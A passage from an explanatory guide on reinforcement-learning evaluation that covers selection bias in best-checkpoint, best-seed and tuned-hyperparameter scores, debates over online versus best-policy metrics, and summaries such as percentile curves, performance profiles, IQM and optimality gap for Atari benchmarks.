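With r = 3 and s = 4, this share is 36%, and the retest averages 104.9. With r = 5 and s = 0, the retest would again give 113.7, because the agent really was that good when it was first tested. The original test scores look the same in both cases, so a reader cannot distinguish luck from real fluctuation using a learning curve alone.

A retested score still tends to fall short of the best checkpoint's true score, because the first test may pick the wrong checkpoint. Suppose two checkpoints have true scores of 100 and 104, and the first test picks the better one 80% of the time. The retest then averages 103.2. Van Hasselt proves that choosing on one set of data and scoring on another never overestimates the true maximum on average, and underestimates it whenever a worse option might be chosen. In general, no estimator of the maximum is unbiased. Because the retest does not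 overestimate on average, selection bias cannot explain why a retested score beats a rival algorithm's.

Researchers have to keep the second test separate from the choice of which checkpoint or score to report. If they report the higher of the first and second scores, or retest the top five checkpoints and report the best result, they are again taking the maximum of noisy numbers. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026) chooses a checkpoint on validation tasks and scores it on a separate benchmark.

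Even after a perfect retest, the best checkpoint's score is a peak, reached by one network at one moment in training. When researchers choose a checkpoint separately for each game, a table of 57 games can contain 57 different stopping times. With five seeds and a separate choice for each run, it can contain 285. The table may be headed "200 million frames" even though some of its networks trained for 40 million and others for 180 million, so no single training length would reproduce it. Someone who wanted such results on a new game would have to test throughout training to find out when to stop, which takes 100 million extra frames in the schedule that Dabney and colleagues used.

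### The best of several seeds

Some researchers also train an algorithm several times with different seeds and report the run with the highest score. A common defence is that a practical user would also keep the best network. Agarwal and colleagues reply that the result then belongs to a different algorithm. If A is the original algorithm, training A five times and keeping the best result is a new algorithm, A⁵. Five runs of A amount to a single run of A⁵, so they cannot show how much the results of A⁵ vary.

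Measuring A⁵ properly requires repeating the whole procedure. Five repetitions require 25 trainings per game, or 1,425 for 57 games. Each run of A⁵ also uses a billion training frames instead of 200 million. A fair comparison would give other algorithms the same billion frames, either in one long run or in five short ones.

Retesting the best network does not solve this problem, because runs often differ in their true scores. If the true final scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of five runs is on average 23 points above the mean. A retest would confirm that the best network is that good, but its score would still not describe what a single training run of A usually produces.

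Selecting over both seeds and checkpoints multiplies the number of candidates. Five runs with 200 checkpoints each give 1,000 test scores. If all the networks are equally good, the highest score will exceed their shared mean by 3.24s on average. Clary and colleagues recommend running each trained agent for many more episodes and publishing the distribution of its scores, which takes far less computation than training more agents. For choosing a single agent, they suggest collecting new scores for the winner or correcting statistically for multiple comparisons.

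### The best of several hyperparameter settings

Hyperparameters are settings that people choose before training, such as the size of each learning step. Researchers usually try several combinations and report the best, which creates the same bias as reporting the best checkpoint. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a researcher can raise an algorithm's reported performance just by trying more combinations, without improving the algorithm. If ten combinations are equally good and each gets five runs, the best average score will be too high by 0.69 standard deviations of a single run (1.54/√5), on average. With 100 combinations, the excess is 1.12.

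Van Hasselt cites an example from classification. Varma and Simon tuned a classifier on an artificial problem where its actual error rate was 50%, and the best setting appeared to have an error rate of 41.7%. When they chose settings on some of the data and measured errors on the rest, the estimate was 54.2%, which is too high.

The usual remedy is to try all the settings with a few runs each, choose the one with the highest average, and train it again with new seeds, usually many more than before. Researchers then report only the new runs. Retesting the old networks would not be enough, because the setting may have scored highest through lucky training runs as well as lucky test episodes.

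Patterson and colleagues consider this a reasonable starting point, but note that it discards all the runs from the first stage and ignores the uncertainty about which setting is best. If stage one picks a mediocre setting and stage two trains it 100 times, the result will be a precise estimate of the wrong setting's performance.

They therefore propose a way to repeat the whole selection with fewer training runs. For each setting, a computer draws at random from the existing runs, as many times as there are runs, and averages the scores it draws. The same run can be drawn more than once. The computer then picks the setting with the highest average, and repeats all of this many times. With eight settings and ten runs each, this takes 80 training runs, whereas 100 repetitions with new runs would take 8,000. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the tuned score is.

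However, the mean of these results is still biased upwards. Each repetition takes the maximum of noisy averages, so by the inequality above, the mean over many repetitions is at least as high as the best average in the original data. Two ways to avoid this are to score the winning setting only on the runs that a given draw left out and to train it again with new seeds.

A fair comparison also needs similar amounts of tuning. Patterson and colleagues suggest giving each algorithm the same number of settings. For example, if one algorithm has a single hyperparameter with six values, another with two hyperparameters could get three values for one and two for the other. Dabney and colleagues limited the problem differently, by tuning QR-DQN on five games and then using the same settings for all 57, so the results on the other 52 games did not influence the choice. Maxima over checkpoints and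 over settings also affected the published Atari scores of CURL and SUNRISE, which a later section examines.

### Bias and real decline in BiGym 2.0

In *BiGym 2.0*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) published both kinds of score for the same runs. In their benchmark, a simulated humanoid robot does household tasks such as moving plates and closing a dishwasher. They trained five of their methods three times on each of nine main tasks, and tested about 20 checkpoints per run with 100 episodes each. Their main score is the average success rate of the last five checkpoints, which they chose because it is fixed in advance. For four of the five methods, they also give the success rate of each run's best checkpoint, averaged over the three runs.

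Since each episode either succeeds or fails, the standard error of a success rate measured over n independent episodes is s = √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true success rate. This error is largest at p = 0.5. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, lists the 95% margins for three test sizes and advises against choosing a checkpoint based on fewer than 500 samples. The last column below adds the amount by which the best score among 20 equally good checkpoints is expected to exceed their true success rate, assuming normal errors.

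| Episodes or samples per test | 95% margin (points) | s (points) | Excess of the best of 20 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | ±16.3 | 8.3 | 15.6 |
| 100 | ±9.8 | 5.0 | 9.3 |
| 500 | ±4.4 | 2.2 | 4.2 |

With 100 episodes per test, the best checkpoint of a run whose true success rate stays constant could score about 9 points above that rate by luck alone. The gaps measured in BiGym 2.0 were similar. In the next table, ACT and Diffusion Policy imitate human demonstrations, CQN-AS combines demonstrations with trial and error, and DEAS applies reinforcement learning only to the recorded demonstrations.

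| Method | Best checkpoint (%) | Last five (%) | Gap (points) | Gap without dishwasher closing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 74.0 | 67.9 | 6.1 | 6.0 |
| Diffusion Policy | 61.1 | 55.7 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| CQN-AS | 59.0 | 50.3 | 8.7 | 7.0 |
| DEAS | 54.4 | 40.8 | 13.6 | 6.6 |

Dishwasher closing accounts for much of the difference between the methods. On this task, the best DEAS checkpoints succeeded in 97.0% of episodes on average, and the last five in 27.2%. If the true success rate had been 27.2% throughout, the best of 20 tests would be expected to reach about 36%, so selection bias can't explain the 69.8-point gap. At least 60 points of it are real decline. Zhang and colleagues also say that performance on this task genuinely declined late in training.

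However, the decline may be narrower than it looks. All 100 episodes of dishwasher closing begin from the same fixed state, so a small change in the network could turn most of them from successes into failures at once. The late checkpoints do fail from that state, but the result doesn't show how much worse they would be from others.

Without this task, the average gaps are between 5.0 and 7.0 points. Luck alone could produce gaps of this size, so they are not evidence that the agents got worse, though they don't rule it out. In the task of loading cups into the dishwasher, for instance, the gap was 12.4 or 12.5 points for three of the four methods. This is somewhat more than the 9.3 expected from luck, which suggests some real fluctuation.

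Other gaps are smaller than the formula predicts. When ACT had to reach two targets at once, its best checkpoints averaged 33.0% and its last five averaged 29.9%. This gap is 3.1 points, while the formula predicts about 8.6 for 20 equally good checkpoints with independent errors. One likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues used the same 100 episode seeds for every checkpoint, so the errors were correlated. Another is that early checkpoints were probably weaker and had little chance of scoring highest.

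The choice of score also changed a ranking. In moving a single plate, ACT led Diffusion Policy by best checkpoint, 70.0% to 67.3%, but trailed it by the average of the last five, 60.1% to 61.7%. That 1.6-point lead is smaller than Diffusion Policy's standard error of about 4 points, so the last-five scores do not show which method is better either. To find out how much of each gap between best-checkpoint and last-five scores was luck, researchers would have to retest the chosen checkpoints on new episode seeds. Any drop in score would estimate the luck, and the remaining gap to the last-five average would estimate the real difference between the chosen checkpoints and the late ones.

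## When a best-checkpoint score is the right measure

A retested best-agent score estimates how well the best network someone could keep from a run performs, while an online score measures how well the agent performs as it learns. Someone who needs a controller for one fixed task can train an agent, test its checkpoints and keep only the best. If the agent gets worse after that checkpoint, they lose only some training time. But an agent that has to keep learning while in use cannot go back to an earlier network without losing what it has learned since, so a collapse does harm. Researchers disagree about which of these situations a benchmark should represent.

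### The case for scoring agents during training

Machado and colleagues favour scores from training because a traditional goal of reinforcement learning is an agent that keeps improving as it gets more data. Testing only after training cannot show whether an agent does this. An agent could explore and play badly throughout training, then get a high score by switching to its best-known actions for the test. Testing the best checkpoint has the same weakness, and it also doesn't show whether the agent stayed as good as it was at its peak.

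Their example is Centipede. Sarsa(λ), the older algorithm with hand-designed features, peaks high and then collapses, while DQN peaks much lower but keeps more of its gains. The best-agent score puts Sarsa(λ) far ahead and doesn't show that either algorithm declined.

Other researchers had proposed using the area under the learning curve, which has the advantage that a brief spike adds little to it. In Centipede, however, it makes Sarsa look much better than DQN, because Sarsa scored so highly before its collapse. Machado and colleagues add that the area cannot distinguish an erratic learner from one that improves steadily.

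They therefore recommend the average over the last k training episodes. To show how this average changes a comparison, the table sets the earlier example run, which peaked at 120 and fell to 50, beside an invented steady run with scores of 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 55, 60, 65, 65 and 65.

| Measure | Run that collapses | Steady run |
|---|---|---|
| Best score | 120 | 65 |
| Mean over the whole run | 67 | 46 |
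| Mean of phases 3 to 5 | 90 | 40 |
| Mean of phases 8 to 10 | 63.3 | 65 |

The steady run scores higher only in the last row, and by a small margin. If training had ended after the fifth phase, the other run's final score would have been 50 points higher. A final score therefore depends on the length of training, which is one reason to report the same average at several points, as Machado and colleagues advise. Reporting earlier scores also lets researchers with less computing power compare their agents after 10 or 50 million frames.

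Their objection to the area under the curve is weaker when the rewards earned during training matter in themselves. If an agent controls a heating system while it learns, every bad day affects the owner, whether it comes early or late. The average over the whole run then measures what the owner cares about, and the run that collapses was better over that period. The final score is more useful to someone who wants to know how well the agent performs now.

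### The case for scoring the best policy

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) make the opposite argument in *GEP-PG*. They studied DDPG, an algorithm for tasks with continuous actions, such as the torque on a joint. Their method, GEP-PG, first tries many policies to produce varied behaviour, without pursuing the reward, and then gives DDPG the recorded experience to learn from.

They compared two scores. Their "final metric", taken from earlier work, averages 100 test episodes, ten for each of the last ten controllers. Their "absolute metric" averages 100 test episodes of the best policy found during the whole run. They object to the final metric because an unstable learner may have had a much better policy earlier, one that a user might want to save. They also argue that an average over several different policies does not mean much.

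The second objection goes too far. An average over the last ten controllers estimates the score a user would get by stopping training at a random moment near the end and keeping the current network. That is meaningful, but a user who can test controllers and choose among them needs a different measure.

The first objection has better support, from Continuous Mountain Car. In this task, a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to gain enough momentum to climb a hill. Reaching the top earns 100 points, and each step subtracts 0.1 times the square of the acceleration. Until the agent has reached the top, it therefore scores best by standing still, and the reward can teach it to stop accelerating. In 1,000 trials of each version, DDPG reached the top within 50,000 steps in 22% of trials when it explored by adding noise to its actions, and in 42% when it added noise to its network.

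Even the runs that found the top were unstable. For GEP-PG on this task, the final metric varied widely between runs, while the absolute metric was almost always good. A reader who saw only the final metric would think many runs had failed, even though nearly all had produced a good controller at some point. Colas and colleagues recommend showing individual runs in such cases, since the average curve mostly reflects how many runs had found the top.

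On Half-Cheetah, where a simulated two-legged body learns to run, the average learning curves kept rising. The best policy was always among the last, and the two metrics were closely correlated. The table gives mean scores over 20 seeds.

| Method | Final metric | Absolute metric | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, noise on actions | 3,596 | 3,943 | 10% |
| DDPG, noise on network | 4,961 | 5,445 | 10% |
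| GEP-PG, noise on actions | 4,521 | 5,033 | 11% |
| GEP-PG, noise on network | 5,740 | 6,118 | 7% |
| Exploration stage alone | 2,105 | 2,140 | 2% |

On Half-Cheetah, both metrics rank the five methods in the same order. The scores differ least for the exploration stage alone, which stores every policy it tries and so cannot lose a good one. Colas and colleagues conclude that the absolute metric is the better one to report. Their argument depends on Mountain Car, where the two metrics disagree, since Half-Cheetah gives little reason to prefer either. They report both, which shows how much an algorithm's result depends on stopping at the right moment.

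### Choosing a checkpoint as part of the algorithm

Both arguments leave open who chooses the checkpoint and with what information. If the algorithm includes a rule for choosing it, and the resources that rule uses count toward the algorithm's budget, the chosen checkpoint's score is the score of a complete method that someone else could run. Researchers then have to state how often the rule tests the policy, how many episodes each test has, how the rule compares two policies, and whether the test episodes count as training.

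TD7, the algorithm from *For SALE* that compares policies by their worst assessment episode, has such a rule. Its predecessor, TD3, was very unstable in simulated robot tasks. Late in training, about 30% of the time, at least one of the next ten tests scored at least 50% lower than the current one. Averaging the curves over ten seeds and ten successive tests hid these drops.

Algorithms like TD3 usually update the network after every step, so the policy changes during an episode and the episode's return doesn't measure any single policy. TD7 instead keeps the current policy fixed for up to 20 assessment episodes and stores the experience for training. It then performs the postponed updates, one for each step played.

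For example, if the stored policy's worst episode scored 80, a new policy that scores 150, 140 and then 60 fails after three episodes, even though its average is higher. Versions of TD7 that compared averages instead of worst episodes reached similar scores after 5 million steps, and neither rule was consistently better.

The assessments take no extra steps in the simulator, but they can slow learning, because the agent keeps collecting data with an outdated policy. When the researchers allowed up to 50 assessment episodes from the start, the score on the Humanoid task after 300,000 steps was 2,060, compared with 5,332 for standard TD7. Standard TD7 avoids most of this slowdown by using a single assessment episode during the first 750,000 steps. It then multiplies the stored policy's score by 0.9 once, because a single episode's score may have been lucky.

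*For SALE* also reports results for TD7 trained without checkpoints for the same number of steps. After 5 million steps, the version with checkpoints scored 13% higher on Walker2d, 8% higher on Humanoid and 6% higher on Hopper, but about 1% lower on HalfCheetah and 2% lower on Ant. The two versions' 95% confidence intervals overlap on all of these tasks except Walker2d. The benefit of checkpoints is therefore moderate and depends on the task when the steps used to select them count toward the algorithm's total.

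### The cost of testing

Most best-agent scores on Atari don't count the frames used for testing. In the schedule that Dabney and colleagues used, each run has 100 million test frames, or about 19 days of play at 60 frames a second. With 57 games and five seeds, the total is 28.5 billion test frames.

Test frames belong in an algorithm's budget when researchers use the tests to pick the best checkpoint, because the tests are then part of the method. A run with 200 million training frames and 100 million test frames therefore uses 300 million. A rival algorithm scored on its last network could use the extra 100 million for training, although test frames need less computing because the network does not learn from them. If researchers test an agent only to draw its learning curve, the test frames need not count, because the results do not affect which network they keep.

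The balance was more lopsided in the experiments of Colas and colleagues. They tested DDPG for ten episodes, or 10,000 steps on Half-Cheetah, after every 2,000 steps of training. A run of 2 million training steps included 1,000 tests and 10 million test steps, five times as many steps as the training. The final metric needs only the last ten tests, or 100,000 steps. The difference may not matter much in a fast simulator, but 10 million extra steps could be infeasible on a physical robot.

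The last-k score recommended by Machado and colleagues needs no test frames, since it uses episodes that the agent plays anyway. However, it does not measure how good the best saved network is.

### Three selection rules compared

Echevarrieta and colleagues measured how well common selection rules find a run's best policy. They trained policies with PPO, a widely used algorithm that learns only from experience collected with its current policy. They ran it with 30 seeds on each of seven simulated control tasks, for a total of 210 runs. The tasks were LunarLanderContinuous, BipedalWalker, Swimmer, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Ant and Walker2d.

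They compared three rules:

- **Last:** keep the most recent policy.
- **Training data:** keep the policy with the highest average over the 50 most recent training episodes.
- **Validation:** test policies in five separate episodes from fixed starting states, and keep the one with the highest average. The rule spaces out the tests so that their computing cost stays at about 20% of the cost of learning.

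The researchers tested every policy in 500 further episodes to find out which was best. These episodes began from starting states that the validation rule had not used, so a lucky validation score for the chosen policy could not inflate its result in the comparison.

They measured how far a run had declined with a quantity they call degradation:

degradation = (best − last) / (best − min(last, mean))

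Here, "best" and "mean" are the highest and average true scores of all policies so far, and "last" is the true score of the current policy. Degradation is 0 when the current policy is the best so far, and 1 when it is no better than the average. If we treat test scores as true scores in the example run that peaks at 120, degradation after the sixth phase is (120 − 100) / (120 − 68.3), or 0.39. By the tenth phase it is 1, because the score of 50 is below the average of 67.

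A second quantity, selection accuracy, describes how good the chosen policy is:

accuracy = (chosen − worst) / (best − worst)

For the validation rule, "best" also includes policies that PPO could have reached by spending the testing time on more training, so the measure accounts for the training time lost to testing.

The researchers divided each run into three phases: early learning, improvement and levelling off. This gave 21 combinations of task and phase, and median degradation was below 0.5 in 18 of them. By task, median degradation ranged from 0.02 in LunarLanderContinuous to 0.44 in Walker2d, and it tended to be higher in the more complex simulations. The last policy and the policy chosen from training data each had a median accuracy of at least 0.75 in 20 of the 21 combinations, while the policy chosen by validation reached that level in all 21.

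These accuracies are less impressive than they seem, because the scale starts at the worst policy of the run, which has often barely begun to learn. In the example run, where the worst score is 10 and the best is 120, a policy that scores 92.5 has an accuracy of 0.75, even though it scores 27.5 points less than the best policy.

Direct comparisons show the differences between the rules more clearly. The table shows how often one rule chose a policy with a higher true score than the policy another rule chose, at three levels of degradation.

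| Comparison | Low (below 0.25) | Middle (0.25 to 0.75) | High (0.75 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation beats last | 66% | 95% | 100% |
| Validation beats training data | 75% | 88% | 92% |
| Training data beats last | 44% | 61% | 80% |

The 100% at high degradation is true almost by definition, because the last policy is then far below the best one and nearly any sensible way of choosing an earlier policy will beat it. The 66% at low degradation is more informative, because the last policy is still close to the best. That figure rose to 81% in the phase where learning had levelled off, which is when researchers usually report results.

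The percentages do not show how large the wins were, and many of those at low degradation must have been small. They also compare the rules after the same amount of learning, so they ignore validation's extra 20% of computing, which the accuracy measure counts. The researchers chose the five episodes and the 20% limit because these settings gave the highest accuracy on the same seven tasks, which may favour validation slightly.

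The training-data rule is weak because its 50 episodes come from several successive policies, include exploratory actions and begin from different starting states. Their average is smooth and tends to lag, so it misses short peaks and reflects drops late. Validation episodes come from a single policy without exploration, and every policy faces the same starting states.

Five episodes are enough to test a policy. When the researchers ranked the policies of a run by five episodes and again by 500, the average rank correlation was between 0.84 and 0.98, depending on the task (1 would mean identical rankings). Longer tests would rank policies more reliably, but a fixed testing budget would allow fewer of them, and good policies would go untested in between. On these tasks, missing good policies did more harm than noisy tests.

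The study does not settle what to do on Atari, because it covers only one algorithm and only tasks with continuous actions. Echevarrieta and colleagues leave Atari-like tasks to future work, along with algorithms that reuse old experience, as DQN does. Such algorithms can update their policies many more times for the same amount of play. With the same amount of testing, a larger share of their policies would go untested, and five episodes might no longer be the best choice. The more general finding, that selection matters little when a run barely declines and a lot when it declines sharply, fits the two tasks of Colas and colleagues.

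### Selection for agents that face new tasks

On Atari, new episodes are enough for a fair second test, but a language model trained to carry out tasks on a computer will face tasks that were not in its training set. If researchers choose its checkpoint by its results on certain tasks, the checkpoint may happen to suit those tasks, and new attempts at them can still overstate how well it does on others. They need one set of tasks for choosing the checkpoint and another for the final score, like the Dev-150 and Final-945 sets described earlier.

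*Credit Where It Matters* trains language models to work in a computer terminal. It splits its pool of tasks into training and validation sets, and reports its main results on two separate benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1. Every method uses the same pool and starts from the same checkpoint, a model already trained on recorded examples.

In one case, the starting checkpoint did better than the trained one. A 9-billion-parameter model initially solved 15.3% of attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.0, but only 11.1% after training on one of the two sources with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method for language models. The reward rose and then fell during training. Including the starting checkpoint among the candidates for selection could have avoided this loss, provided that the validation tasks were similar enough to the benchmark to reveal it. Validation tasks from the training pool may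 not be, so the checkpoint that scores best on them may not score best on the benchmark.

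## Percentile curves and other summaries across games

Best-agent and online scores both give one number per game, so researchers must summarise 57 numbers with a few. Bellemare and colleagues found in their 2013 benchmark that a single game could dominate the mean. They normalised each game's scores using those of simple policies, which earned at most about 2 points in Zaxxon. Their agent LSH earned 3,365 there, giving it a normalised score of roughly 1,700, which added about 30 to its average over 55 games. Zaxxon alone made LSH look far better on average than the other four agents. They therefore also reported medians and the distribution of scores across games. Percentile curves show how chosen percentiles of that distribution change during training.

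### How to build a percentile curve

1. At one point in training, take one normalised score for each game, such as the average training score over the latest million frames.
2. Sort the 57 scores from lowest to highest.
3. Read off the score at the chosen percentile.
4. Repeat this at every point in training and join the results with a line.

With several seeds, step 1 usually averages them first, a choice that the next section examines.

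A percentile often falls between two games. The usual convention is linear interpolation, which puts percentile p of n sorted scores at position

1 + (n − 1) × p/100.

For 57 games, the 10th percentile is at position 6.6, which is 60% of the way from the sixth-lowest score to the seventh-lowest. If those two scores are 0.04 and 0.09, the 10th percentile is 0.07. The median is the 29th score. The table gives the positions for the full set and for two smaller sets that appear later in this section.

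| Percentile | 57 games | 26 games | 10 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 3.8 | 2.25 | 1.45 |
| 10th | 6.6 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 25th | 15 | 7.25 | 3.25 |
| 50th | 29 | 13.5 | 5.5 |
| 75th | 43 | 19.75 | 7.75 |
| 90th | 51.4 | 23.5 | 9.1 |

Another convention takes the nearest whole rank, which for the 10th percentile of 57 games is the sixth-lowest score. The results can differ noticeably when neighbouring scores are far apart. If the sixth-lowest score is 0.02 and the seventh-lowest is 0.30, interpolation gives 0.19 and the nearest rank gives 0.02.

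### The percentile figure for QR-DQN

Dabney and colleagues plotted the 10th, 20th, 30th, 40th and 50th percentiles of the training scores for QR-DQN and earlier algorithms, and drew three conclusions.

The first is that early in training, most algorithms do worse than random play on at least 10% of the games. In the figure, their 10th percentile is below zero, so the sixth-lowest score is also negative and at least six games are below the random reference. An agent can do worse than random if its untrained network selects the same action in nearly every situation. Bellemare and colleagues tested policies that always take the same action. In Boxing, the best of these lost by 25 points on average, while random play lost by 1.

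The second conclusion is that QR-DQN learned about as quickly as prioritised replay, a version of DQN that trains more often on the moves it predicted badly, and reached higher scores by the end of training.

The third is that some games remained unsolved. After 200 million frames, the 10th percentile was still below 10% of the human reference for every algorithm. Dabney and colleagues describe this as 10% of games on which all the algorithms fall short. The curves support a slightly weaker claim, that each algorithm fell short on at least six games. These weren't necessarily the same games for every algorithm, although many of them probably were.

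Dabney and colleagues left out the percentiles above the median because their scale would have dwarfed the lower half, which they considered more informative. They say the upper percentiles showed a similar trend. But the games above the median account for most of the mean. In their table of best-agent scores, the stronger version of QR-DQN has a mean of 915% and a median of 211%. The lower 29 games score at most 211% each, so they contribute at most 107 points to the mean, and the other 28 games supply at least 808. Readers of the percentile figure therefore can't tell how much an algorithm gained or lost on the games that dominate its mean.

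### The game behind the curve changes

Sorting discards the names of the games. The game at the 10th percentile may be Venture after 50 million frames and Solaris after 100 million, and it may be different again for another algorithm. A percentile curve is therefore not the learning curve of any game, and a higher curve does not mean that an algorithm wins on most games. Suppose algorithms A and B have these scores on three games:

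| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 3.1 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 3.1 |

B is higher by 0.1 at every percentile, yet it loses to A on games 2 and 3. The same construction works for any number of games, so with 57 games B could be higher at every percentile and still lose 56 of them. An algorithm that wins every game, however, is also higher at every percentile.

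The rows could also be one algorithm's scores at two points in training, with A before B. All its percentile curves would rise, even though the agent got worse at two of the three games.

B isn't necessarily the worse algorithm in this example. It wins one game by 2.1 points and loses the others by 0.9 each, so its mean is higher. Someone who cares only about the spread of scores would prefer B, while someone who needs good results on games 2 and 3 would prefer A. They have to compare the algorithms game by game to see the difference.

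Such a comparison takes the difference on each game and then summarises those differences. In the example, the differences B − A are 2.1, −0.9 and −0.9, so the median difference is −0.9, even though B's median is 0.1 higher than A's. *Short-to-Long* (2026) reports this kind of paired result for a new method of learning long-term values, comparing it with an existing agent on 57 games with four paired seeds per game. The new method was better on 40 games, and the median difference was 0.049 on the human-normalised scale. When the paper groups differences of up to 0.01 in either direction separately, 36 games improved, 11 hardly changed and 10 got worse. A chart with one bar per game shows where the gains and losses occurred.

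Bellemare and colleagues counted only the games on which a statistical test found a difference between two algorithms. Their agent BASS beat a simpler variant on 32 games and lost on 18. They warn that this method magnifies small differences, because a tiny but reliable advantage counts as much as a large one.

### Axis scale and choice of percentiles

The highest scores on Atari can make the rest of a plot unreadable. For example, DeepMind's planning agent MuZero reached 27,469% of the human reference in Beam Rider, according to *Agent57*. On a linear axis 10 centimetres high with that score at the top, human-level play would be about a third of a millimetre above zero.

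A logarithmic axis solves this problem but cannot show zero or negative scores, which were the basis of the first conclusion about QR-DQN. One remedy is an axis that is linear near zero and logarithmic further out. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* uses such an axis, which switches from linear to logarithmic at 0.1, for its charts of the improvement in each game. Another remedy is to draw the lower and upper percentiles in separate panels, each with its own linear axis.

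The scale affects how large a gain looks. On a logarithmic axis, a rise from 0.1 to 1 takes up as much space as a rise from 1 to 10, although the second is ten times larger in normalised points. Agarwal and colleagues point out that compressing high scores implies further points there are worth less, which may be wrong for games where high scores are especially hard to get.

The 5th and 95th percentiles are usually less stable than the median. With 57 games, the 5th percentile depends only on the third- and fourth-lowest scores, so one unusual game can move it a lot. The 95th percentile has the same weakness, and it also tends to depend on games where the human reference barely exceeds random play. The median is the score of one game, but the scores ranked next to it are usually close, so replacing that game with another changes the median less.

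### Performance profiles

A performance profile shows the same distribution as a set of percentile curves, but at a single moment. The horizontal axis shows a threshold τ, and the vertical axis shows the fraction of scores above it:

F(τ) = (number of scores above τ) / (number of scores).

A percentile curve shows how the score at one percentile changes over time, while a profile shows every percentile at a single time. The score at a given percentile is where the profile crosses the matching height. The median is at a height of 50%, and the 10th percentile is at 90%, because 90% of the scores are higher.

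Bellemare and colleagues drew such curves in 2013 under the name "score distribution". *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) uses the same version, which counts games. At τ = 1, the height of its curve is the fraction of the 57 games on which the agent beats the human reference. Agarwal and colleagues recommend counting runs instead. Five seeds per game give 285 scores, so one outlier run can move the curve by at most 1/285 at any threshold.

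One algorithm stochastically dominates another if its profile is never lower and is higher somewhere. An algorithm can dominate another and still lose most of the games, as B does against A in the three-game example. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) compares an ensemble of five large networks with a single network on 26 games. The ensemble had the highest profile overall but won only 15 games.

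Profiles often cross, which means that each algorithm leads over a different range of scores. Agarwal and colleagues found that IQN, a successor of QR-DQN, had more runs than Rainbow above thresholds of 2 and higher, but fewer above lower thresholds.

Several of the single-number summaries below correspond to areas on the profile. If no score is negative, the area under the curve is the mean score, because a game with score x counts as above the threshold from τ = 0 to τ = x. For A, whose scores are 1, 2 and 3, the area is 1 from τ = 0 to 1, 2/3 from 1 to 2, and 1/3 from 2 to 3. These add up to 2, the mean of A's scores.

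Lim, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, object that the usual plot draws attention to high scores and hides differences between low ones. Agarwal and colleagues also show a version that can fix this by making the distance between two thresholds proportional to the share of runs between them. Crowded regions then take up more space, but areas under the curve no longer correspond to the mean.

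A profile over many games also mixes differences in difficulty between games with differences in results between seeds, and a gentle slope can come from either. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies the variation between seeds. It measures the distance between two percentiles of the runs on each task, because drawing a separate profile for each task would have required inspecting 108 plots.

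### Mean, median, interquartile mean and optimality gap

Four common summaries reduce an algorithm's scores to one number.

The **mean** is the sum of all the games' scores divided by the number of games. The **median** is the middle score after sorting, or the average of the two middle scores if the number of games is even. Researchers usually average each game's scores across seeds before computing the median.

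The **interquartile mean** (IQM) pools the runs from all games, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. With 285 runs, it leaves out 71 at each end and averages the middle 143. On a profile, it is the average score between the heights of 25% and 75%.

The **optimality gap** measures how far scores fall short of a target γ, usually 1:

optimality gap = average of max(0, γ − x) over all runs.

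Lower values are better, and scores above the target count as zero. The target can be something other than human play. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) sets it at the level of an expert.

The table below uses real scores to show what each summary fails to capture. Lim and colleagues list normalised scores for the 26 games of Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows only about two hours of play per game. Each score is an average over four agents that learn a model of the game. The highest are 6.35 in Boxing and 5.33 in Krull, and the lowest is 0.014 in Seaquest. The first row summarises these scores, and the other rows show the effect of invented changes. Because the list has one score per game, the IQM here leaves out the six lowest and six highest scores.

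| Scores | Mean | Median | IQM | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As listed | 1.10 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Boxing doubles to 12.7 | 1.34 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| The six lowest games rise to 0.19 | 1.13 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| The 12 lowest games fall to 0 | 1.03 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The agents' average is above the human reference in only ten of the 26 games, yet the mean of 1.10 is slightly above human level. Without Boxing and Krull, the mean would be 0.70. The distortion can be worse on larger benchmarks. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) reports results for seven algorithms on 56 Atari games, and their means are between 2.6 and 7.7 times their medians.

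The median does not change even if the agents fail completely on 12 of the 26 games. *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (2020) calls the median unreliable partly because only a few games usually influence it. The human reference score in some games is so high that normalising by it makes the differences between algorithms tiny, so the paper also reports scores normalised by DQN's results after 50 million steps.

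The IQM averages the middle half of the runs, so the losses in the last row lower it. Agarwal and colleagues recommend it because extreme scores affect it little and it needs fewer runs than the median for a precise estimate. However, improvements in the lowest quarter don't change it unless they lift runs out of that quarter. Lim and colleagues object that it removes entire games instead of statistical anomalies. In principle it can do either, since it sorts runs and not games. *SUN* (2026) describes an exploration method that failed on some seeds of the hardest simulated mazes. The IQM excluded those failures, while the mean and median included them. On Atari, scores usually differ much more between games than between seeds, so Lim and colleagues' objection largely holds there. If the five runs of each game score close together, the IQM leaves out about 14 of the 57 games at each end.

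The optimality gap shrinks with every improvement below human level, including those in the worst games, but improvements above human level don't change it. An agent that improves from 1 to 10 in every game keeps a gap of zero. Between 0 and 1, a gain of 0.1 counts the same whether it starts from 0 or from 0.9, even if the first is harder to achieve.

Researchers have proposed other summaries for specific purposes:

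- Agarwal and colleagues suggest the mean of the lowest 25% of runs as a measure of progress on the hardest tasks. It covers just the part that the IQM discards at the low end. For the list above, using the six lowest games, it is 0.065.
- They also suggest the fraction of runs above human level. It ignores how far above or below the runs are.
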